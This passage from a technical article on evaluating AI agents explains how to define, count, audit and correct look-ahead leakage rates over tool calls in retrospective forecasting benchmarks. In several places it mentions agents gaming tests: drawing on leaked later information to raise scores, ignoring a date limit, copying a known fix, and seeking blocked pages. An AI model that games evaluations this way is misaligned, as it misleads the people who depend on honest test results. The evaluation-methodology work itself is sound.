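The result would look much the same even if the agent had used many later papers and then stopped, because of how the benchmark calculates the score. Retrieval accuracy is the average of two halves. In the first, the agent has to find one particular paper. It scored 50.00% both with and without the limit, and citing later papers as well wouldn't prevent it from finding the right one. In the second, the agent has to find all the references of a review article, and its score is the overlap between the two lists:

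overlap = papers on both lists / papers on either list

This half rose from 0.36% to 0.53%. It can change very little even when the agent follows the instruction fully. Suppose a review has 150 references and the agent lists 100 papers, one of them correct. The overlap is 1/249, or 0.40%. If ten of the 100 were published after the as-of date and the agent drops them all, the overlap becomes 1/239, or 0.42%. Dropping a tenth of the agent's sources therefore raises the average of the two halves by only about 0.01 percentage points.

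*ADRA-Bank* also scored whether the agent's reports agreed with statements about the original paper. With the date limit, this accuracy fell from 62.69% to 58.59% on research papers and rose from 57.19% to 60.22% on reviews. Losing helpful later material could explain the drop but not the rise. The unrestricted scores match those the benchmark reports for a 20-task sample, so the comparison probably used only those tasks, and both changes could easily be chance.

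Counting the later papers the agent opened, with and without the instruction, would distinguish between the explanations. If the count was near zero in both cases, there was little leakage to begin with. If it was high in both, the agent ignored the instruction. If it was much lower with the instruction, the instruction worked, but the accuracy score was not sensitive enough to show the change.

### Training a model to respect dates

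If models don't check facts against a date by default, developers can try to train them to do it. The obvious method is to train a model to imitate many correct answers. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* argues that this can't be enough, because whether an answer is correct depends on the date. "Elon Musk owns Twitter" is acceptable as of 2023 but a leak as of 2015, so the model needs to learn the relation between an answer and a date.

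The paper's method, temporal critique fine-tuning, trains a model to judge answers instead of producing them. A stronger model, such as GPT-5.4, receives a question, an as-of date and a possible answer. It explains which claims came after that date, then gives a verdict. The smaller model learns to write the same explanations and verdicts. Each factual question appears in 12 versions, which combine three as-of dates (1, 14 and 30 days before the event), two wordings and two positions for the date limit. The variation is meant to stop the model from relying on a particular phrase.

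After training, the model answers questions directly. The method reduced average leakage by 41.89 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and by 37.79 points for Qwen2.5 14B. These large reductions weaken premise 4 considerably. However, both models are small and answered without tools, and the training addresses what the model writes, so it can't prevent a search engine from returning an edited page.

Fan and colleagues trained an agent that does use tools, a 7-billion-parameter model called LegalSearch-R1. It learned by trial and error on legal questions from different years, with a reward for each correct answer. During training, the number of its queries that mentioned a time rose from about 100 to more than 250 per step. In the final tests, it wrote 502 such queries on familiar kinds of question and 537 on new ones, while the four existing agents wrote 97 to 227. When asked to recite the version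 of a law that applied in a given year, it scored 96.73 out of 100 for matching the text, compared with 63.30 for the best competing model.

The training can't be the whole explanation for the change in search behaviour, although Fan and colleagues credit it. LegalSearch-R1 started from the same model and trained on the same legal data as the four comparison agents, but it had a different training method and a tool for finding laws that filters them by when they were valid. Its success at reciting laws therefore depends a good deal on this filter, which is outside the model. A version without the tool ended training with an average reward of 0.469, compared with 0.561 for the full system.

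The reward also encouraged the agent to respect the date, because applying the 2023 version of a law to a 2010 case produced a wrong answer. In retrospective forecasting, the same kind of training would instead teach an agent to look for pages containing the outcome, because finding the outcome gives it the right answer. A developer who wanted to train a forecaster this way would need either tools that exclude later information or a separate penalty for using it.

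### What the instruction is good for

An agent still needs to know its as-of date. Without it, the Northport agent could not tell whether "by 30 September 2025" lies in the past or the future, and might reasonably search for the opening date. An agent that knows the date can also interpret words such as "latest" and "this year" correctly, and may make fewer calls for material it isn't allowed to use.

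The instruction is most useful against memory leakage, which tool filters cannot prevent. The experiments without tools suggest that it should explicitly forbid later information, come before the question, and have the model restate the date before answering. These measures are easy to add, but evaluators should test them on the model they are using because the effect can vary. In *ExAnte*, with the same added sentence, GPT-4o had a leakage rate of 7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 44%.

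For tool replies, telling the agent to ignore later information is a poor substitute for enforcing a date limit in the harness. When Li and colleagues built the as-of date into the tools of their biomedical benchmark, the agents made 17,429 tool calls, and none of the 8,071 records they received was dated after it. That result didn't depend on the agents understanding or following the rule.

A written limit also helps an evaluator interpret a leak. In LeakBench, every September run of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra without the instruction used information from after admission, but those agents had been told only to maximise a score, so they broke no rule they were given. If an agent leaks after receiving a clear limit, the evaluator learns that the agent did not follow an instruction, as well as that the test allowed the leak.

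## Defining a leakage rate for tool calls

Researchers count look-ahead leakage in many ways, but apparently nobody has published a leakage rate over tool calls for tasks set at a past date. Li and colleagues come closest with their biomedical benchmark, but they counted late records, not the calls that returned them. Their 17,429 calls returned only 8,071 records, so at least 9,358 calls must have returned none, unless the count merges duplicates. One late record from one call would have given a leakage rate of 0.012% over records but 0.006% over calls.

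Privacy research does have a rate over calls. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPrivacyBench*, tested whether agents send private facts to tools that don't need them. In a clinic's booking system, for example, the payment tool needs the last digits of a patient's card but not the symptoms. A call is leaky if the agent's request contains at least one fact that the tool has no authorisation to receive. For a run with K calls:

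Lₖ = 1 if call k sends an unauthorised fact, and 0 otherwise

leaky tool call rate = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K) / K

Hu and colleagues added this rate because their main metric, which counts individual facts, doesn't show whether leakage occurred in one call or many. The same problem arises with dates. Suppose an agent makes ten searches that return five results each, and five of the 50 results contain later information. The rate over results is 10%. If all five came from one search, the rate over calls is also 10%, but if they came from five different searches, it is 50%.

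The tool-call leakage rate defined below adapts this privacy metric and is not an established standard. It measures leakage in the replies the agent receives instead of in what the agent sends, because look-ahead leakage arrives in the reply. It also checks each item's availability time instead of the tool's authorisation.

### Four events in a tool call

Between the agent's request and its final answer, four different things can go wrong. For call k in a run with as-of date t, let qₖ be the request, Rₖ the items that the tool returns, and Oₖ the items that remain after any filter. Each event below equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't:

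- askₖ: the request qₖ seeks information that became available after t
- returnₖ: some item e in Rₖ has available(e) > t
- reachₖ: some item e in Oₖ has available(e) > t
- relyₖ: reachₖ = 1, and the answer would have been different without the late items in Oₖ

Each event has its own rate, which is its sum over all calls divided by K. The tool-call leakage rate uses the third event, because look-ahead leakage means that later information entered the agent's context:

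tool-call leakage rate = (reach₁ + reach₂ + … + reach_K) / K

The other events help an evaluator find the fault.

| Event | Where the fault lies | In the Northport test |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent looks for information it may not use | It searches for "Northport tram first month passenger numbers" |
| Return | The tool's date limit fails | The search returns the project page dated 2023, with the opening date in its text |
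| Reach | The filter misses a late item, or there is no filter | The page enters the agent's context |
| Rely | The agent's reasoning uses the late item | The forecast falls from 40% to 1% |

An agent can ask for later information or receive it, and either can happen without the other. In the Tesla case, the agent received it without asking. Whether a call counts as asking depends on what the agent knew when it made the request. A search for the Northport tram's opening date doesn't count if the agent is looking for the date the council has announced. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of how training affects tool use, shows the judge only the run up to a call when assessing whether the tool and its arguments were appropriate. This is sensible because a judge who has already read a leaky reply might see bad intent in an ordinary query.

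Every late item that reaches the agent was first returned by the tool, so dividing the number that reach the agent by the number returned gives the share that the filter misses. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports both counts for search results. A second language model checked all 2,272 returned results and flagged 341 of them (15.0%) as leaks. The filter had already removed 320 of these. Of the 1,377 results that the agent saw, 21 were flagged (1.5%). The filter therefore missed about 6% of the flagged results, and the leakage rate before filtering was ten times the rate after it. The 15.0% rate is the relevant one for anyone who reuses the search tool without the filter. The filter also removed 577 results that the second model considered clean, so counting every removal as a leak would have put the tool's rate at 39.5% or more.

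### Counting reliance

Reliance is hard to express as a rate per call because a run has many calls but only one answer, and several late items may have influenced that answer together. Evaluators therefore usually count reliance per answer or per claim within an answer.

*ForeSci* searched its agents' answers for names, such as those of AI methods, that first became public after the as-of date. A name counted as "hard leakage" only if it met five conditions, one of which was that it appeared as an exact phrase in the answer. The audit also traced whether each name could have come from the question, the retrieved text or the model's memory. It confirmed no cases in a sample of 2,500 for each of two models. A rule this strict makes a confirmed case convincing, but it can miss reliance on later information that leaves no such phrase, as it would with the Northport agent's change from 40% to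 1%.

A rate over claims, like the one Liu and colleagues use, counts a decisive claim and a passing remark equally. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) instead weights each claim by its effect on the prediction. It measures this effect with Shapley values, which average how much the prediction changes when a claim is added to different combinations of the other claims. If an agent makes five claims and the one leaked claim accounts for 60% of their total effect, the unweighted rate is 20% and the weighted rate is 60%. Zhang and colleagues designed the metric for memory leakage, but an evaluator could also apply it to claims taken from tool replies. In both cases, it covers only the claims that the model states.

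### What to divide by

Suppose run A has 12 tool calls, which return 44 items in total. Two calls request later information, and five replies contain some, with seven late items in total. There is no filter, so the agent receives everything the tools return. Two of the 12 calls go to a calculator, which can't return anything with a date.

| What the evaluator counts | Run A | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
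| Calls that ask for later information | 2 of 12 | 16.7% |
| Calls whose reply contains later information | 5 of 12 | 41.7% |
| The same, without calculator calls | 5 of 10 | 50.0% |
| Returned items that are late | 7 of 44 | 15.9% |
| Runs with at least one late item | 1 of 1 | 100% |

All five figures describe the same run, and someone could reasonably call any of them "the leakage rate".

**All calls** is the simplest denominator, but the count depends on what else the agent does. If run A had used the calculator 12 more times, its rate would have fallen from 41.7% to 20.8% with the same leaks. The count also depends on the harness. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents in business settings, counts each call separately even when the agent sends several at once. In Ma and colleagues' harness, one model step may also contain several searches. An evaluator who counted steps instead of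 calls would get a smaller denominator from the same log and probably a higher rate.

Dividing by **calls able to return dated content** avoids the calculator problem. The main metric in ToolPrivacyBench similarly divides by the number of occasions on which an agent could have sent a fact to the wrong tool. Hu and colleagues also calculate it for each tool and kind of destination, and the differences are large. Agents sent forbidden facts to support tickets on 51% of possible occasions and to handoff notes on 35%. Search and page reading should have separate rates for the same reason. Chai and colleagues note that their agents opened pages less often than they searched, but that each opened page contained much more text. A combined rate will change if the agent merely reads more pages per search.

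The number of **returned items** is the natural denominator for judging a search engine or a filter, but it isn't always clear what counts as one item. A page reader may return 10,000 words as a single item, while a search returns a list of short excerpts. An edited page with six late sentences still counts as one late item.

The number of **runs** is the denominator to use when deciding which results to trust. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), in which agents find their own financial data and build a trading strategy, fails an entire run if the agent uses any information from after the as-of date. Bo and colleagues count each type of time-related violation at most once per audited task. In both cases, one late item has the same effect as 50. That makes sense if a single item can give away the answer, but it makes long runs look worse than short ones.

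Judging a whole run also requires checking the whole run. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) uses a check much like the two-run detector that Fonseca tested. In recorded runs from 2026, when the check altered the data from fixed days onwards, it missed three of four planted kinds of leak every time. It caught all four when the alterations instead started on the nearest day to each fixed day on which the agent made a decision.

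The leakage rate per **question** differs from the rate per run when the evaluator runs each question more than once. If a question counts as leaky when any of its runs leaks, more runs can only raise the rate. For example, if each run independently has a 24% chance of leaking, three runs per question would make 56% of questions leaky. The rate also depends on which questions the evaluator counts. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the 21 flagged results belonged to 14 questions, which were 18.4% of the 76 questions that involved a web search but 7.0% of all 200.

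### Combining several runs

Run B, like the Northport run, has three calls, one of which returns later information. There are two ways to combine it with run A:

pooled rate = all leaky calls / all calls = (5 + 1) / (12 + 3) = 40.0%

average of the runs = (5/12 + 1/3) / 2 = 37.5%

The pooled rate is the chance that a call picked at random from the log is leaky, so long runs contribute more to it. *PRIOR* likewise warns that in its own figures, a run with several calls counts once in a rate over runs and several times in a rate over calls. The average of the per-run rates weights each run equally, so it describes a typical run better, but one leaky call in a very short run can change it a lot.

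The two results are close here, but they can differ much more. If run A had 120 calls with 50 leaks and run B had one call with no leak, the pooled rate would be 41.3% and the average of the two runs' rates would be 20.8%.

A run without tool calls has no leakage rate because its denominator is zero. GPT-5.3 Codex produced such runs when it answered the Monaco question without searching. Counting these runs as 0% lowers the average. An evaluator who excludes them should report how many there were. Rates for different models should also stay separate, because a model that searches eight times as much as another would dominate a pooled rate.

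### From items to runs

A low item rate can hide a high run rate because each run contains many items. Only a third of the Google pages that El Lahib and colleagues checked contained later information, yet nearly every question had at least one such page. If each item has the same chance p of being late, and the items are independent, then a run with n items has at least one late item with probability

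1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n items are clean. Ma and colleagues found later information in 1.37% of the results that had passed their filter. Their agents could make up to four searches with five results each, so n is at most 20:

1 − (1 − 0.0137)²⁰ = 24.1%

An item rate that looks negligible could therefore mean that almost a quarter of runs contain a leak. That estimate is too high for their benchmark, because the filter removed more than half of the results before the agents saw them. In the records of four of their models, an average of 7.1 results per run remained, and with n = 7.1 the formula gives a leak in about 9% of runs.

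The formula also assumes that late items are spread at random, but in practice they tend to cluster. A search about a finished football match may return five reports of the score, while a search about a treaty under negotiation returns none. An agent that repeats a search in slightly different words will get many of the same pages again. Clustering concentrates late items in fewer runs and leaves more runs clean.

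Take 1,000 runs with 20 items each. At 1.37%, there are 274 late items among the 20,000.

| How the 274 late items fall | Runs with a leak | Run rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| One each in 274 different runs | 274 | 27.4% |
| Independently | about 241 | 24.1% |
| In groups of four | about 69 | 6.9% |
| Packed into as few runs as possible | 14 | 1.4% |

For runs of equal length, the run rate lies between p and n × p. Here that range is too wide for the item rate alone to give a useful estimate of how many runs are affected. If the logs exist, the evaluator should count the affected runs directly and use the formula only for planning a test.

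The audit in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* flagged 1.5% of the results its agent saw, and the agent saw about 18 results per web-search question. If the flagged results had been independent, about 24% of these questions would have had at least one, but 18.4% did. Clustering should lower the figure in this way, although the number of results varied between questions, and with only 76 questions some of the gap may be chance.

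*Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for quantitative finance, found a more extreme cluster of leaks. An automatic check of 3,897 candidate programs flagged 627 for possibly reading a day's market data before it was available. The researchers traced each case through the code and cleared 417 programs that actually read the previous day's data. The remaining 210 all came from a single agent configuration, so the overall rate of 5.4% is too low for that configuration and too high for the others, which had no confirmed leaks.

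Clustering also affects how certain a leakage rate is. Twelve leaky calls from one badly chosen question provide much less evidence than twelve from different questions. Ma and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of their accuracy scores by resampling the questions 2,000 times, keeping the three runs of each question together. The same procedure works for leakage rates. Resampling individual calls instead of questions would make the rate look more precise than it is.

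### Undated, blocked and repeated items

Many returned items have no reliable date. If evaluators count them as clean, the rate will be too low, and if they leave them out, they assume that undated items leak as often as dated ones. Giving a range is safer. Suppose ten of run A's 44 items have no usable date and appear in three calls whose replies otherwise look clean. Then between 7 and 17 items are late (15.9% to 38.6%), and between 5 and 8 calls are leaky (41.7% to 66.7%). Items with placeholder dates, such as the 1 January date that Li and colleagues found in a literature database, should be counted as undated.

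Chai and colleagues point out that a search result may have no date while the page behind it has one. If the agent later opens the page and it is from after the as-of date, the evaluator can correct the search result's label. The search was already a leak if its excerpt contained information from after that date.

A leakage rate needs a separate rule for blocked calls. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tests agents on simulated company software behind a gateway that blocks any call that would change data. The gateway records the full content of each blocked call, and the graders treat the call as if it had succeeded. This suggests counting a blocked request for later information as an "ask" but not as a "reach". Otherwise, an agent that tried to get forbidden information would look obedient just because the harness stopped it. An agent may also try the same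 forbidden page at five addresses, so it is worth reporting the number of distinct items requested as well as the number of attempts.

The way a harness blocks an item can reveal information. The search tool of Chai and colleagues silently omits blocked results, but their page reader returns the notice "[ACCESS RESTRICTED]". An agent that gets this notice for a page called "Northport tram: opening day photos" can guess that the line has opened. The leak would then be the title, which would have come from an earlier reply.

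Agents often repeat identical reads, which *BizAgentBench* defines as reads with the same tool name, arguments and response as an earlier read in the same run. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, successful runs averaged 13.7 of these and failed runs 18.5. If three of run A's five leaky calls were identical reads of one page, merging them would leave three leaky calls out of ten, and the rate would fall from 41.7% to 30.0%. The unmerged rate measures how often later information entered the context, while the merged rate counts each separate failure once. The definition must include the response because a page may change between two reads and contain later information only the second time.

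### Weighting leaks by severity

A leakage rate can mislead if it counts a match result and an updated staff list equally, so one may want to weight the leaks. Hu and colleagues do this for private facts, giving a medical condition more weight than the status of an order. In tasks about credit-card risk, agents leaked on 42.2% of the possible occasions, or 46.9% after weighting, so the more sensitive facts leaked at a somewhat higher rate.

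This method doesn't carry over directly to later information. A private fact has a severity whether or not it leaks, so it can appear in both the numerator and the denominator. A clean web page has no severity. One substitute is to score each leaky call by its worst item, using the 0 to 4 scale of El Lahib and colleagues, and divide by the highest possible total. If the five leaky calls in run A score 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weighted rate is

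(1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / (4 × 12) = 22.9%

But there is no reason to treat a page that reveals the answer as exactly four times as bad as one that doesn't help at all. Reporting the rate at several thresholds avoids this problem. In run A, 41.7% of calls returned some later information, 16.7% returned at least a major signal, and 8.3% returned the answer.

### Agents that search less

An agent can lower its run rate by searching less, because the fewer items it receives, the less likely it is that one of them is late. An agent that never searches can't have any tool leakage.

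In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B averaged 3.7 searches per run at its default setting and 2.2 at its low reasoning setting. If 1.37% of the results were late at both settings, the low setting would have fewer leaky runs even though its search tool and filter were no better. The model also scored lower on the forecasting questions at the low setting, 57.7 compared with 66.2. Searching less may have contributed to that drop, but the reduced reasoning probably explains some of it.

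Hu and colleagues measure task completion for this reason. On the part of their benchmark adapted from existing tests, Kimi K2.5 had the best overall privacy score, with a leakage index of 15.8 compared with 17.8 for Claude Opus 4.7. A reader who saw only the leakage index would choose Kimi K2.5, even though it scored 83.2 for completing the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 94.7.

A task score is harder to use as a safeguard in retrospective forecasting, because leaks can raise it. An agent that searches more may score better because it found legitimate evidence or because it found leaked answers. Readers therefore need the number of calls and items per run to tell whether a low leakage rate comes from clean tools or from an agent that hardly used them.

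### What a report should state

A leakage rate needs enough detail for a reader to recalculate it and compare it with another. At a minimum, a report should state:

- the as-of date, what counts as later information, and who or what applied that rule
- which event it counts (ask, return, reach or rely), and whether the count comes before or after filtering
- the numerator and denominator as whole numbers, with the calls it includes and a separate rate for each tool
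- whether it pools calls or averages runs, and how it treats runs without calls
- the number of late items and of affected runs and questions
- how it counts undated items, blocked calls and repeated reads
- the uncertainty, calculated by question
- the number of calls per run, the task score, and what the model could recall without tools

Zero leaks need an upper limit. *ForeSci* gives one of 0.15% for its 0 cases in 2,500, from a standard formula that for zero leaks in n independent calls reduces to about

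3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For a single run with 12 clean calls, this gives 24%, so one clean run is weak evidence that the tools are safe.

For runs A and B, suppose that run B's replies contain 11 items, one of them late, and that its leaky call reveals the answer. The central part of the report could then read:

Across two runs on different questions, later information reached the agent in 6 of 15 tool calls (40.0%), or 6 of the 13 calls that could return dated content. Three more calls returned undated items, so the true figure may be as high as 9 of 15. Of the 55 returned items, 8 were late and 10 were undated. Both runs were affected, and 2 of the 15 calls revealed the answer. There was no filter, the harness blocked no calls, and the agent repeated none. Two questions are too few to estimate the uncertainty.

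## Finding leaks in agent logs

To calculate a leakage rate, an evaluator must decide for each tool call whether the reply contained later information. The final score doesn't show this, so the evaluator has to read the log, the saved record of each run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a coding agent earns the same score whether it understood a bug or copied the fix from the project's version history.

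Before the test, the evaluator sets up the harness to save every tool reply, because unsaved replies can't be labeled later. After the test, the evaluator chooses which calls to read, labels them, checks the labels against human judgment, and works out how far off the resulting leak rate could be.

### What to save

The table shows a useful record of the third call in the Northport run.

| What to save | In the Northport run | What it is for |
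|---|---|---|
| The agent's request | "Northport tram signalling tests" | Shows whether the agent asked for later information |
| Arguments added by the harness | Latest date: 1 June 2025 | Shows whether the date limit was on |
| Clock time of the call | 3 December 2026, 10:14 UTC | Shows when the search engine answered |
| Raw reply | Every result, with its full text, title, address and date | Needed to count what the tool returned |
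| Filter decisions | Keep or drop for each result, with a reason | Needed to find the filter's mistakes |
| Filtered reply | The exact text added to the context | Needed to count what reached the agent |

The harness should save each page's text as well as its address, because the page may change before anyone reads the log. Ma and colleagues recorded every query and the number of results before and after filtering, but some of their records lack the raw results. To replay those searches later, they had to send the queries to the search service again. A repeated search can return different pages, so it can't show what the first agent received.

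Later information can also arrive outside the list of results. Some search services add a written summary, which may repeat facts from a result that the filter has removed. Error messages can contain it too. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe a safety test in which error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in a test. Similarly, an error message for a moved page could include an address ending in "tram-opening-november-2025".

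### Which calls to read

Evaluators should read the most suspicious runs first. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successful runs that took unusually few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. In a forecasting test, a forecast that jumps close to 0% or 100% after a single tool call is also suspicious.

Suspicious runs can't provide the overall rate, because they probably leak more than the rest. For that, the evaluator needs a random sample, or a sample with known proportions. Suppose a log has 4,000 calls, 400 of them from suspicious runs. The evaluator reads 200 calls from each group and finds 60 leaks among the suspicious ones (30%) and 10 among the others (5%). The raw share is 70 out of 400, or 17.5%. Weighting each group by its size gives

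(0.30 × 400 + 0.05 × 3,600) / 4,000 = 7.5%

The evaluator should also sample the same unit that the leakage rate counts, and read all of it. For a rate over tool calls, this means reading every item in each sampled call. For a rate over runs, it means reading each sampled run in full. If a search returns five results and only one contains information from after the cutoff, reading one result at random will miss the leak four times out of five.

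### Three ways to label a result

The cheapest method compares the date attached to a page with the as-of date. A second method searches the text for later dates or for telltale phrases. The third has a person or an LLM judge read the text and decide when its contents could first have been known. These invented results for the Northport question, with its as-of date of 1 June 2025, show how the methods differ:

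| Result | Attached date | Dates in the text | Careful reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 article: "The line will open in August 2025" | Clean | Leak (wrong) | Clean |
| Project page dated 2023: "Since opening on 14 November 2025" | Clean (wrong) | Leak | Leak |
| Project page dated 2023: "Passengers have praised the new trams" | Clean (wrong) | Clean (wrong) | Leak |
| Council report from 2024, given a 2026 date when the website moved | Leak (wrong) | Clean | Clean |

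*LEAP* (2026), a method for making probability forecasts with language models, combined the first two checks. Its audit compared every retrieved page's timestamp with the as-of date and searched for wording that revealed the answer or suggested that the page was written after the outcome. The audit found no leaks, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because an edited page can keep its old timestamp and may not contain any of the expected phrases.

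Dubois and colleagues ran into the same limitation when they looked for cases where a model refused a task. Their program searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but when they read the logs by hand, they found clear refusals that contained no obvious keyword. Phrases that reveal an outcome are at least as varied.

An LLM judge can handle unexpected wording but can get a simple date comparison wrong. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, with an as-of date of 15 April 2026, the model that filtered the results dropped a page from September 2025 because it misjudged the page as later than the as-of date. In a safer design, the model extracts the page's date and ordinary code compares it with the as-of date.

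Zhang and colleagues prompt their judge to find the earliest date on which the public could have verified a claim, and to treat the date attached to the claim only as a candidate. Their system then searches the web for doubtful cases and judges them again. This takes more work than reading a timestamp, but it estimates availability time directly.

### Did it happen, or was it only planned?

The hardest cases for a judge are texts that mention a date after the as-of date. Such a text may report an event, announce a plan, make a prediction, or describe what usually happens at that time of year. If a statement s reports that an event has happened, nobody could have known it before the event:

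available(s) ≥ time of the event

A report of an event after the as-of date is therefore always a leak. For any other statement, the judge has to find out when it became public. Four statements about the Northport tram show the difference:

| Statement | First published | As of 1 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "The line will open in August" | April 2025 | Clean: an old plan |
| "Trams start running on 14 November" | September 2025 | Leak: a new plan |
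| "The line opened on 14 November" | November 2025 | Leak: a later event |
| "The signalling tests in May failed" | 20 June 2025 | Leak: an earlier event, reported later |

The second statement is especially easy to mislabel, because headlines often use the present tense for both plans and reports. If the page has no reliable date, even a careful reader may be unable to tell whether the statement is a plan or a report, and the evaluator should count it as undated.

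*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes two pages that one model wrongly flagged as leaks and another cleared. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which filtered the search results, flagged the page about typical June weather, but the auditing model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, correctly cleared it. Grok wrongly flagged an August 2024 report on the conflict in Ethiopia, which Gemini had kept because its content was old. The as-of date was 27 April 2025, and the page contained a link titled "Ethiopia situation update (30 April 2025)". The link does show that an update appeared on 30 April, but not what happened. An audit needs a written rule for such traces, or two careful labellers will disagree about them.

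Ma and colleagues avoided many of these disputes by counting only reports of events that happened after the as-of date. Of the four Northport statements, only "The line opened on 14 November" clearly counts under this rule. The announcement of the November opening would pass the audit because it is a schedule, although their filter was meant to remove such results beforehand. The report of the failed tests would probably pass both the filter and the audit, because the tests took place in May.

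### Checking the judge against people

El Lahib and colleagues measured how often their LLM judge was wrong by comparing its scores with human labels on 134 documents, with at least 19 for each score from 0 to 4. Two people labelled separate parts of the set, reviewed each other's labels, and settled disagreements by discussion. The judge's score matched the human label for 76.1% of the documents, counting scores 0 and 1 as the same because documents with either score don't help a forecaster. With so few documents, the 95% interval is wide, from about 68% to 83%.

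Most disagreements were small. The weighted kappa was 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing a 2 with a 4 counts four times as much as confusing a 3 with a 4. The judge's F1 score for detecting pages that reveal the answer was 0.82. F1 combines the share of the judge's flags that were right with the share of such pages it found.

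These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because El Lahib and colleagues tested the judge on the same 134 documents they had used to check its instructions while improving them. A fairer test would use documents set aside until the instructions were final. The people labeling the documents also saw each other's labels before agreeing on a final one, so the test doesn't measure how often two people working separately would agree.

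The judge also had the outcome of each question, which it needed to recognise pages that revealed the answer. But having the outcome may lead a judge to mistake a correct forecast for a leak. One solution is to label each page twice. In the first pass, the judge sees only the page and the as-of date, and decides whether the page contains any information from after that date. In the second, it also gets the question and the answer, and scores how serious the leak is.

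#### Correcting the rate

Agreement alone doesn't tell an evaluator how to correct a leakage rate. For that, the evaluator needs two numbers from the documents that people labelled: the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of real leaks that it flags, and its specificity q₀, the share of clean items that it clears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the share of items a judge marks is generally a biased estimate of the true share. If the true leakage rate is θ, the judge will on average flag

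f = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term is the leaks it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (f + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 5% of calls, catches 90% of leaks and clears 97% of clean calls. The corrected leak rate is (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 2.3%, less than half the flagged rate. If the judge cleared only 95% of clean calls, the corrected rate would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. When leaks are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the flagged rate, so it is often worth having people check every flagged item.

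The correction adds uncertainty because q₁ and q₀ are estimated from a limited number of labelled documents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting intervals for both and stating which kinds of randomness the final rate's interval covers. It also warns against assuming that a judge makes the same errors for every model under test. The errors could differ if, for example, one agent mostly retrieves match reports, which are easy to label, while another retrieves undated policy pages.

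### Four audits that measure different things

| Audit | What it examined | Who labelled it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 10,000 filtered search results, chosen at random | OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol, with people checking all flagged results and 1,000 others | 137 leaks (1.37%) |
| *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* | 2,272 search results, 1,377 of which the agent saw | Grok 4.1 Fast, without people | 21 flags among the results seen (1.5%) |
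| *ForeSci* | 5,000 final answers | A search for exact names, then people | 0 leaks |
| El Lahib and colleagues | 134 web pages | gpt-oss-120b, compared with people | 76.1% agreement |

The first two rates look almost the same, but they have different standing. People confirmed all 137 of the leaks that GPT 6.1 Sol found. Nobody checked Grok's 21 flags, and a judge that wrongly flagged just 1.5% of clean results would produce about as many flags from a log with no leaks at all. Grok may also have missed some leaks, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 1.5%. (The paper's own table puts the number of results the agent saw at 1,375 instead of 1,377, which doesn't change the percentage.)

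The tests also differed in difficulty. Ma and colleagues set each as-of date one day before the recorded outcome, while many questions in the other benchmark had horizons of 7, 30 or 90 days. The two audits used different search engines, filters and definitions of a leak. Even if both rates were exact, we couldn't tell from them which filter works better.

*ForeSci* found zero leaks, but its agents had no web access, and its audit looked for later knowledge in what they wrote, not in what they read. An automatic search flagged 117 mentions of names for people to check. The reviewers concluded that none was a leak, because the agents were proposing things to develop rather than describing things that already existed.

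El Lahib and colleagues' 76.1% measures the quality of a judge, not the rate of leakage, and only on a labelled set chosen to include many leaks of every severity. In their full audit, two thirds of the Google pages contained no later information, so false alarms would matter more there.

To compare two harnesses fairly, an evaluator would need to run the same agent on the same questions with each, then have the same judge apply the same definition of leakage to both logs. People would also have to check a sample from each log.

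### What zero leaks can hide

Finding no leaks in a sample doesn't prove that there are none, just as no general test can prove that a pipeline is free of look-ahead. But it does limit how common they can be. If each item leaks with probability p, the chance that n independent items are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

This is called the rule of three. After 100 checks with no leaks, the 95% upper bound on the leakage rate is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. The formula given earlier, 3.84 / (n + 3.84), gives a slightly higher bound.

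The rule shows how many leaks Ma and colleagues could have missed. GPT 6.1 Sol cleared 9,863 of the 10,000 results. People checked 1,000 of these and found no leaks, which left 8,863 unchecked:

- upper bound on the leakage rate among cleared results: 3 / 1,000 = 0.3%
- leaks that could remain: 0.003 × 8,863 ≈ 27
- highest total rate: (137 + 27) / 10,000 = 1.64%

The judge could therefore have missed 27 of 164 leaks, or about one in six, without the check revealing it. This is still a good result, because even the higher rate is close to the published one. The estimate of 27 assumes that the people made no mistakes and that the checks were independent. The checks may not have been independent, because the results came from only 300 questions and pages about the same question tend to be similar. A very pessimistic evaluator could count each question as a single check, which would raise the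 bound to 1% and the number of possible hidden leaks to about 89.

For *ForeSci*, the rule gives 3 / 5,000 = 0.06%, while the more cautious formula gives the published bound of 0.08%. Both apply only to leaks that the audit was able to detect. If its search for names caught only half of the leaks that fit its definition, the bound would double. More generally, for a detector with sensitivity q₁ and no false alarms, it is about

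3 / (n × q₁)

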